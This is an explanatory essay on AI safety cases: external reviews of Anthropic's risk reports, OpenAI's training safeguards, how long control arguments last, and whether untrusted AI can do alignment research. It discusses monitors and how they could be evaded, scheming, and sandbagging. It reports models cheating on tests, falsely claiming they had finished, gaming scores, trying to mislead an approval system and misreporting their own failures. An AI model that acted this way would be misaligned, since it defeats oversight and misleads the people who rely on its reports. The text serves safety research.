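METR's March 2026 review, of the Opus 4.6 report, was more critical. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence, including a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR added its own measurements of the model's capabilities. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results of the alignment assessment. It also pointed out some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It recommended investigating test awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

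These criticisms question whether passing the assessment shows that a model is aligned. An assessment that misses a minor fault might still catch severe, pervasive misalignment, which would have many more chances to appear. But an assessment can miss minor faults even when the model isn't hiding anything, so each missed fault is a reason to think the assessment is less sensitive than its designers hoped.

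METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. When METR wrote this, nobody knew about the January intrusion by an early version of the same model. That intrusion happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still true, but it was less reassuring than it seemed.

Models that stay inside a company have no such record of public use. Mythos Preview had only a limited release, and Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may be sensible, but the developer then lacks the kind of evidence that made METR more confident about Opus 4.6, and has to rely more on its own tests and monitoring, which outsiders cannot easily check.

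METR had less information for its review of the August report than for its earlier reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

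The first report to carry a higher rating received the least thorough of the three reviews. A reviewer who sees only the finished argument can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described, but cannot tell whether the developer overlooked something. Fuller access can help with this. The fourth incident, for example, came to light because Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the limited review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expected later reviews to have different terms. METR did get extensive non-public data for its review of another part of the August report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed an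 early warning threshold.

METR also tried to compare companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could study the models and safeguards directly instead of judging the developer's written argument about them. This matters most for a claim like Claim 1, where the developer's own failure to find a problem is part of the evidence.

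### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for safety cases that begin earlier, while a model is still in training. The company wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

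Starting during training partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- For alignment training, OpenAI checks the data and the scoring for flaws that would reward bad behaviour. It also looks for signs that a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them.
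- For containment, it secures both the closed environment in which the model runs and the systems that host that environment. Red teams keep looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, it aims to catch every known type of misaligned behaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

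Alignment training tries to remove the hazard, while containment and monitoring are control measures in case the training fails. None of the three is an inability argument, which makes sense for a model in training because its abilities are still growing and its developer may not yet know what it can do.

OpenAI also wants someone outside the training team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a "dissent report" with a separate estimate of the risk. This resembles Haddon-Cave's "risk cases", except that the dissenter works for the developer. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run, so in principle the dissenter needs to convince only one of them to stop it.

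OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 after two pauses in training that year, describes how the company's safeguards change as a model moves from research to release. During research, OpenAI mainly relies on containment. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before staff can use it more widely, then monitors it closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and against misalignment at a much larger scale.

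Control is therefore strictest when OpenAI knows least about the model. Evidence of alignment helps to justify giving the model more freedom, and OpenAI then relies more on the remaining safeguards. The alignment tests must be reliable enough to support that decision, but they have the same problem as Anthropic's assessment, because a misaligned model can pass a test it recognises. The containment also relies partly on AI, since OpenAI has its strongest models continually test it for weaknesses, and this helps only if the models report what they find.

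Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro was much simpler. It relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of the model's awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's "stealth" is close to Anthropic's "covert capabilities", but the two companies draw different conclusions when a model lacks it. DeepMind inferred directly that a model without stealth could not cause severe harm, whatever its aims. Anthropic infers that a model without covert capabilities would have revealed any severe misalignment, so one that has revealed none is probably aligned.

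Both arguments fail if the model turns out to be stealthy. DeepMind's would then provide no reason to think the model was safe, while Anthropic would still have its safeguards and whatever it knew about how training shapes a model's aims, though both would be weaker. However, Anthropic's eight interdependent claims are harder for a reader to check than DeepMind's one claim about ability.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability, then control, then alignment. Anthropic instead used alignment evidence starting with its first report, and OpenAI combines alignment with control from the start of training. Alignment is therefore already part of the safety case, but only as evidence about particular models over a limited period. The larger task of finding methods that will also work on much more capable systems is still postponed. After reviewing the pilot report in 2025,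 METR said it had not yet seen any rigorous plan for dealing with AI sabotage in the long run.

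## How long the arguments last as AI improves

Inability and control arguments both stop working once models become capable enough, so a developer who uses them to postpone alignment needs to know how long they will last. Nobody has measured this directly. If AI progress continues at the rate in METR's latest figures, safeguards that work until models can do tasks eight times as long as they can now would last less than a year.

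### Why both arguments expire

Inability arguments stop working once AI reaches the lower end of the control window, and control arguments stop working once it reaches the upper end. Better safeguards raise the upper end.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* follows this sequence for a model that tries to bribe, blackmail, persuade or deceive its developer's staff. At first the developer can argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, such as planning ahead and working out what people believe. But models become more persuasive as they get larger and think for longer, and new abilities often appear suddenly. The developer then needs safeguards that detect manipulation, restrict what passes between the model and the staff, and help the staff resist. Once the model can get past those, the developer has only an alignment argument left, and the paper calls current methods of supporting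 one largely insufficient.

A control argument can also stop being valid while the safeguards still work. A human red team's success rate at getting past the safeguards is an upper bound on the model's only until the model is as skilled as the red team. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Getting past safeguards is different work, but some of it involves code, so human red teams may no longer be much better at it than models. Red teams can ask the model itself to devise attacks, but a scheming model might withhold its best ones.

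Anthropic's alignment evidence can expire too, since it relies on the company's models lacking strong covert capabilities.

### How wide the control window is

One critic of control research uses an invented scale of intelligence to argue that such research helps only with a narrow range of models. On this scale, a misaligned model needs 200 points to take over if nobody has done any control research. The most cost-effective measures, such as having models monitor one another, staging temptations to misbehave, and training simple detectors on a model's internal activity, might raise that to 225. A developer could then use models between 200 and 225 points that would otherwise take over.

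The main benefit is the alignment research done in that window, so the window is worth more if it is wide and if it comes late, when models are better researchers. The critic expects it to be narrow and early. To take over, a model has to solve many problems that nobody trained it to solve, from escaping the company to seizing power, so a model with 200 points is already a formidable opponent. Widening the window means containing an even stronger one. Monitors improve along with the models they watch, but they may collude with those models, and developers may not get better at detecting collusion as quickly.

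Alignment researchers work on problems with training methods and data rather than against an intelligent opponent. The critic expects these problems to get harder more slowly than control does as models improve, and so expects alignment methods to keep working after control has failed.

The critic estimates that about four times as many people work on alignment as on control, and that the ratio should be about eight to one. The critic guesses that an extra researcher would do four times as much good in alignment as in control, but halves that advantage because so few people work on control. The remaining two-to-one advantage roughly fits the proposal to double the ratio. The extra alignment researchers would come from other fields, such as interpretability, rather than from control.

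Mark Xu's guess in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* was much closer to one to one. Of the people who replied to the critic, one preferred three or four to one and another two or three to one, which would leave the present balance roughly as it is or move it moderately towards control.

Their best objection was that the window starts too late on this scale. Well before a model could take over, it might sabotage alignment research, hide its abilities, or run copies of itself inside the company without permission. Preventing this could make later models safer. If control is already useful at 150 points, it helps over a range of 75 points instead of 25. Control may also help with models that aren't scheming. One reply described a hypothetical model that cheats on 10% of hard-to-check tasks, and suggested that monitoring its reasoning and having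 it redo suspicious work might cut that to 2%.

The replies also questioned whether alignment would outlast control. One respondent argued that training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that only looks aligned, so the training process can work against alignment researchers. With control, a developer can avoid training the model against the detectors, and then only the model itself is trying to defeat them. The respondent therefore expected control to keep working long after alignment failed, unless alignment turned out to be easy. The respondent also admitted to having applied a double standard by expecting alignment methods, but not control, to work for superintelligence.

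Control could also make misalignment more likely. Future models will train on text about how developers treat current ones, and might learn to play the part of an untrusted adversary. A defender of control answered that this misalignment would probably be cartoonish and not very dangerous. Developers could reduce the risk with little effort by being honest with models about how much they distrust them.

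None of these people had evidence for a width of 25 points, or for any other width. Even if everyone agreed on a width, how long the window lasted would depend on how quickly models improved. If models gained five points a month, a 25-point window would last five months.

### From capability to months

METR's measure of capability, the time horizon, can at least be plotted against dates. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long experts take over each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds where the chance is 50%.

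*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, at about 50 minutes. It found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, although these tasks came from a new and harder set with checkable answers.

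Suppose a developer improves its safeguards so that they remain sound for models with *k* times the time horizon that the old safeguards could handle. Then

months gained = doubling time × log₂(*k*)

| Doubling time | Twice the time horizon | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 10.8 months |
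| 1.8 months (if progress doubles in speed) | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |

At the current pace, safeguards that hold for four times the time horizon extend a safety case by about seven months, and safeguards that hold for eight times extend it by about eleven. If the time horizon doubles twice as fast, these gains halve. A developer that starts building the safeguards only when it needs them also loses the time they take to build. If that is three months, as in Redwood's example, a gain of 7.2 months shrinks to 4.2, and a gain of 3.6 months shrinks to 0.6.

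The arguments would fail even sooner if progress steadily accelerated. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the time horizon would grow eightfold in just under nine months. The safeguards would last no more than 18 months, however many doublings they could withstand.

Task length does not measure the ability to defeat safeguards. A model might be able to do a week's worth of programming but not deceive a monitor, or it might find a simple way around the safeguards long before it could do that much work. The table converts growth in task length by a given factor into months, but nobody knows how much growth a given safeguard can withstand.

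Even as a measure of general ability, the time horizon has an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For tasks shorter than two minutes or longer than 30, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which is some reassurance for calculations about today's models.

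AI may progress differently on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not change how many months better safeguards add, because that depends only on the growth rate. It could delay the start of the window, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If dangerous abilities grow at that slower rate, control provides more time than the table suggests.

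The rate that applies may depend on the kind of attack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify than in coding and mathematics. METR's November tests included some of these hard-to-verify tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A model can practise breaking into computer systems in training because each attempt either works or doesn't, whereas slowly winning over a team of researchers gives much less clear feedback. Technical safeguards might therefore become inadequate sooner than safeguards against manipulation.

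### Faster research inside Anthropic

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, but a safety case for use inside a company also has to cover unreleased ones. The best evidence on how fast such models are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

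The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

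Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Outsiders therefore have to take the most worrying conclusions largely on trust.

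Safeguards that would have lasted a year at Anthropic's earlier pace would last about nine months if progress is 1.3 times as fast, six months if it is twice as fast, and four months if it is three times as fast. Halving the current doubling time of 3.6 months because of METR's assessment would be a mistake, since that figure already reflects some of the acceleration. The bottom row of the table would apply only if progress sped up again, or if internal models were improving much faster than public ones. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, one of the main advocates of control, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which would have let safeguards last longer.

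A shorter window would matter less if alignment research sped up by the same amount. Redwood's example assumed a 30-fold speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates a much smaller speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra reasons that models improve through both better methods and more computing power, so if AI has doubled the overall pace through better methods alone, it must have made the discovery of those methods about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which limits the effect of speeding up their own work, so Cotra thinks AI may have made that work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

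If alignment research depends just as heavily on experiments, it too would become only two to three times as fast. Seven months of control would then allow as much research as 14 to 21 months at the ordinary pace, and eleven months would allow as much as just under three years. Alignment research that needs fewer experiments would speed up more. Decisions by governments and company boards might not speed up at all.

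The window will be even shorter if the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up would lead to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also moved its predictions earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. An eleven-month window that opened in December 2026 would end in November 2027, so many of the models it had to cover might be close to that level.

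The assessment does not show that the speed-up will compound. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, separate from what it uses for training. Allowing for this extra computing power brings AI's share below half. Progress would then depend more on how fast the company can add computing power, and governments could slow progress by restricting that computing power.

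Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling at Anthropic makes it unlikely that a shortage of computing power will prevent any speed-up, but a shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. That alone would shorten a seven-month gain to between two and four months.

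### Knowing when the threshold has passed

A developer that expects its argument to expire could plan to stop relying on it in time, but might not notice when that time comes. Anthropic has struggled even with the easier task of measuring how much AI speeds up its own research. Its February report relied partly on a staff survey about model use. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough.

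The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Small changes in method could therefore decide whether the company reported a speedup above or below two.

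METR wrote in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, but it was assessing the models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. Time horizons now double in slightly less time than that. METR also warns that it may not measure a new public model until some time after release, and that it skips some models altogether.

Delays like these mean a developer has to leave a margin. If it takes six months to find out that models have reached a given level, their time horizon will have grown to about 3.2 times that level. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, it would have grown tenfold. An early warning therefore has to be set well below the real threshold, and further below it as progress speeds up. The developer also has to guess where the real threshold is.

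The ability to defeat safeguards is harder to track than the pace of research, because a scheming model benefits from hiding it. A developer could track how often its red team succeeds against each new model. A rise from 1% to 2% and then to 4% would show that the limit is approaching. But the developer might get no warning if the ability appears suddenly or the model holds back during tests.

A developer can look for signs that the red team's attacks are no longer an upper bound on what the model could do by asking the model for ways around the safeguards and comparing them with the ones its human experts find. If the model's are as good or better, the control argument needs new support, even if no attack has yet succeeded in deployment. If they are worse, the model may be less able than the experts or may be holding back, so the result can't show that the control argument is still valid.

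## Whether AI that is not trusted can do alignment research

Extra months of control bring alignment closer only if they produce alignment research that people can trust. A misaligned model might sabotage that research or hold back its best ideas, and even a model with no hidden aims might make mistakes that nobody notices. AI might also speed up capability research as much as alignment research, so that superintelligence still arrives before alignment is solved. Control measures deal mainly with sabotage, so a company with excellent ones could still fail because of unnoticed mistakes or faster capability research.

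### An AI researcher as good as the best people

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed aiming for an "alignment MVP", meaning AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is well short of an aligned superintelligence. He took the term from Leike, who adapted it from the business term "minimum viable product".

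An aligned superintelligence would qualify as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP first and use its help to align the superintelligence. They might be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. They wouldn't have to hand everything over to the MVP, since they could keep checking its work and step in when they saw a problem.

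Carlsmith thinks some developer will probably have a model capable of first-rate alignment research before anyone loses control of an AI. An AI that could escape human control could probably also do such research, not least because it would eventually have to align its own successors. The difficulty is getting the model to do the research safely and knowing whether the results are good.

### Which research people can check

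People can judge research by examining the result or by considering how it was produced. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague who hands them a paper was trying to get it right. They have much less evidence that an AI was trying to get it right, so they have to rely more on examining the result.

AI can help them do that. They can split a hard question into easier ones, have AI systems debate it, or train a model to imitate a slow and careful review. Carlsmith considers it an open question how much these methods can help. A large team of people hired online for small tasks probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even if AI systems debated it for them. But an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, and work at that level is easier to judge than superhuman work.

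Researchers can also use a model's behavior on tasks they can check to predict its behavior on tasks they can't. This can work well for an honest model, but a scheming model could do good work only where it expects to be checked.

How much any of this helps depends on the research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
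| "Number go up" | Whether a score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Working out what a model's internal activity represents |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Deciding which threats a safety case has to cover |

He is fairly optimistic about alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of judging work in physics and biology. Their record in philosophy and in predicting the future is much weaker, and experts in those fields still disagree. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve how they check AI's scientific work, although the improvements might come too late for alignment.

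Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to make the rest easier to check. AI could run large numbers of experiments on debate and similar methods, or do far more work on reading models' internal activity than people have time for. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. People would still have to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether the MVP was safe, and he accepts that this is partly conceptual work.

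He also puts his hope in automating alignment research because he doesn't want to count on alignment being easy, AI progress being slow, or a long global pause. He thinks people have "a real shot" at doing this safely, but could easily fail for practical reasons. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on. Companies might not put in enough effort or computing power, or might leave too little time.

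### If the AI is scheming

The first AIs to do alignment research might not be schemers. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and if progress was fast, the first models able to do top-level research would probably resemble them. If those first models did scheme by default, developers might be able to detect or prevent it.

The remaining option is to get good research out of a model that is scheming. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. A developer who tried it would have to show that the work was free of sabotage, get the model to do its best, and block every other route to a catastrophe in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks it should be used only temporarily, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later models. It is more promising for experiments than for conceptual work, because the developer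 can't fall back on trusting the model.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with than sabotage in one respect, because a reviewer may find a planted error in a paper, but a withheld idea leaves nothing to find. If the model's work is mediocre, the developer also has to work out why. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Poor results of this kind could come from deliberate sandbagging, a lack of relevant training, or the developer's own safeguards. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that filters meant to prevent misuse sometimes interfere when models attempt alignment tasks.

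A developer could turn the filters off and give the model the same technical problem twice, once as safety research and once as ordinary engineering. A worse result on the safety version would suggest sandbagging. Equal results would be less informative, since a capable scheming model might notice the comparison.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt treat getting useful research from a scheming model and getting it from an honest one as separate problems. With an honest model, the main difficulty is checking its output, and Greenblatt doubts that methods designed for scheming models will help much with that.

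### Mistakes that nobody intends

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026) assumes that the AI is not scheming. It also sets aside the case where people and AI fail to find a solution together, because people would then know they had failed. The paper warns about research that looks convincing but is wrong, and that makes people confident that a misaligned AI is safe.

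They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align and assess the next. People start with a model that isn't scheming. It helps them produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that its successor isn't scheming either. If that probability is high enough, people deploy the successor, which helps to assess the model after that. AI gradually takes over more of the work.

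The assessment depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Researchers cannot put the model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how far the results apply to high-stakes situations.

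Another is combining evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and AI researchers produce ten studies that find nothing wrong. A model that wasn't scheming would pass every study, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass them all. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, even if every study reports its own results correctly.

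Human researchers make such mistakes too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until new experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Researchers in most sciences can be wrong for a while without serious harm, but in alignment, people might discover the mistake only after putting a dangerous model to use.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research:

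- Training rewards AI for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, it might give a file a name that tells the model under test that the researchers are looking for scheming.
- Copies of a model share the same weights and training, so their mistakes are more alike than those of different people.
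- AI produces so much research that people may not see how the pieces of evidence depend on one another.
- Aligning superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

This argument is a prediction rather than a measurement, though Bowkis and colleagues do have evidence that current models prefer apparent success to admitting failure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Researchers caught these cases, but nobody knows how many subtler ones they miss.

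In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much more research AI could produce than people could read. If a company ran 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. The readers wouldn't need to see every failed attempt, but they would have to rely on something else, probably another AI, to choose what they read.

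Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI to do these tasks reliably:

- **Generalisation.** Developers could train a model on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might become good at designing them. To confirm this, however, researchers would have to be able to recognise a well-designed test.
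- **Scalable oversight.** People could use AI to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the parts would still be matters on which experts disagree, and existing methods don't explain how to put the answers back together when their errors are related.

They propose experiments to measure how serious the problem is. Researchers could give non-experts a question that an expert can answer, and see which kinds of AI help them reach the right answer. They could give an AI the records of a finished research project that it didn't see in training and ask it to continue. A red team could also use AI to hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with its own AI.

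Carlsmith and the institute both consider untestable judgements the hardest part, and both want more experiments on how to check AI's work. They differ on how far testable research can get without such judgements. Carlsmith hopes that people can do most of the conceptual work needed for an alignment MVP. Bowkis and colleagues think even apparently straightforward experiments involve fuzzy judgements, since someone has to choose which behaviour to look for and decide what counts as an example of it.

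### What AI researchers have achieved so far

Experiments in 2026 gave AI a free hand on alignment problems with a measurable result. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model with labels from a weaker one. This resembles the problem people will face when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

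performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The copies worked 800 hours in total, probably several times as many as the two people, and cost about $18,000.

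The result held up only partly elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, it improved performance by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's existing knowledge, but they also observed that the AI's ideas tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data.

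The AI also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, it noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, it ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. It also found it could learn the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching its score. The researchers blocked some of these tricks, and the AI found new ones. They could recognise the cheating because they understood the problem well, but they might have missed it on a problem whose answer nobody knew.

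In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems, choosing ten known faults that included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it did better on several benchmarks without becoming noticeably less capable. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

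The AI reduced all ten faults. Its best methods also improved scores on a benchmark it had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

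Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the chain of generations in the institute's paper. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The improved model scored 65% on a test that simulated difficult situations, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that test, so the test may overstate how well the method worked. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

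Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the judge that confirmed the cheating, so the two could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the AI wasn't trying hard to avoid detection.

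In both studies, people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues found that starting the AI from a human idea didn't improve its results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied AI that creates benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that AI was not good enough at locating cheating in research. AI therefore needs little human guidance once it has a good measure of success, but people are still important in devising one. Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

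*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found similar weaknesses in ordinary research work. It graded six models by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff, and the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model can put a false claim in its results without scheming, and a reader who saw only the summary would probably have believed this one.

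In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch did not design its tasks to measure alignment research. Better general research skills would prevent mistakes like the one with the token budget, but might also make the remaining mistakes more convincing.

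### Why mathematics is easier to trust

People can have good reason to trust mathematics produced by an AI they don't trust. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions were in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A false step would have failed the check, so nobody had to read the whole proof or ask what Claude was trying to achieve.

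People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already agree on how to state it. There is no agreed formal statement of "this model will not try to cause a catastrophe". An AI could correctly prove a theorem about a simplified version of training or debate, but the theorem would be irrelevant if real models or human judges don't behave as it assumes.

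In some parts of alignment research, as in mathematics, a result is easy to check once someone has found it. If an AI claims that a certain prompt makes a model lie, people can try the prompt, but they can't confirm a claim that no such prompt exists by trying prompts. An untrusted AI is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Even then, a scheming AI might withhold the most worrying prompts.

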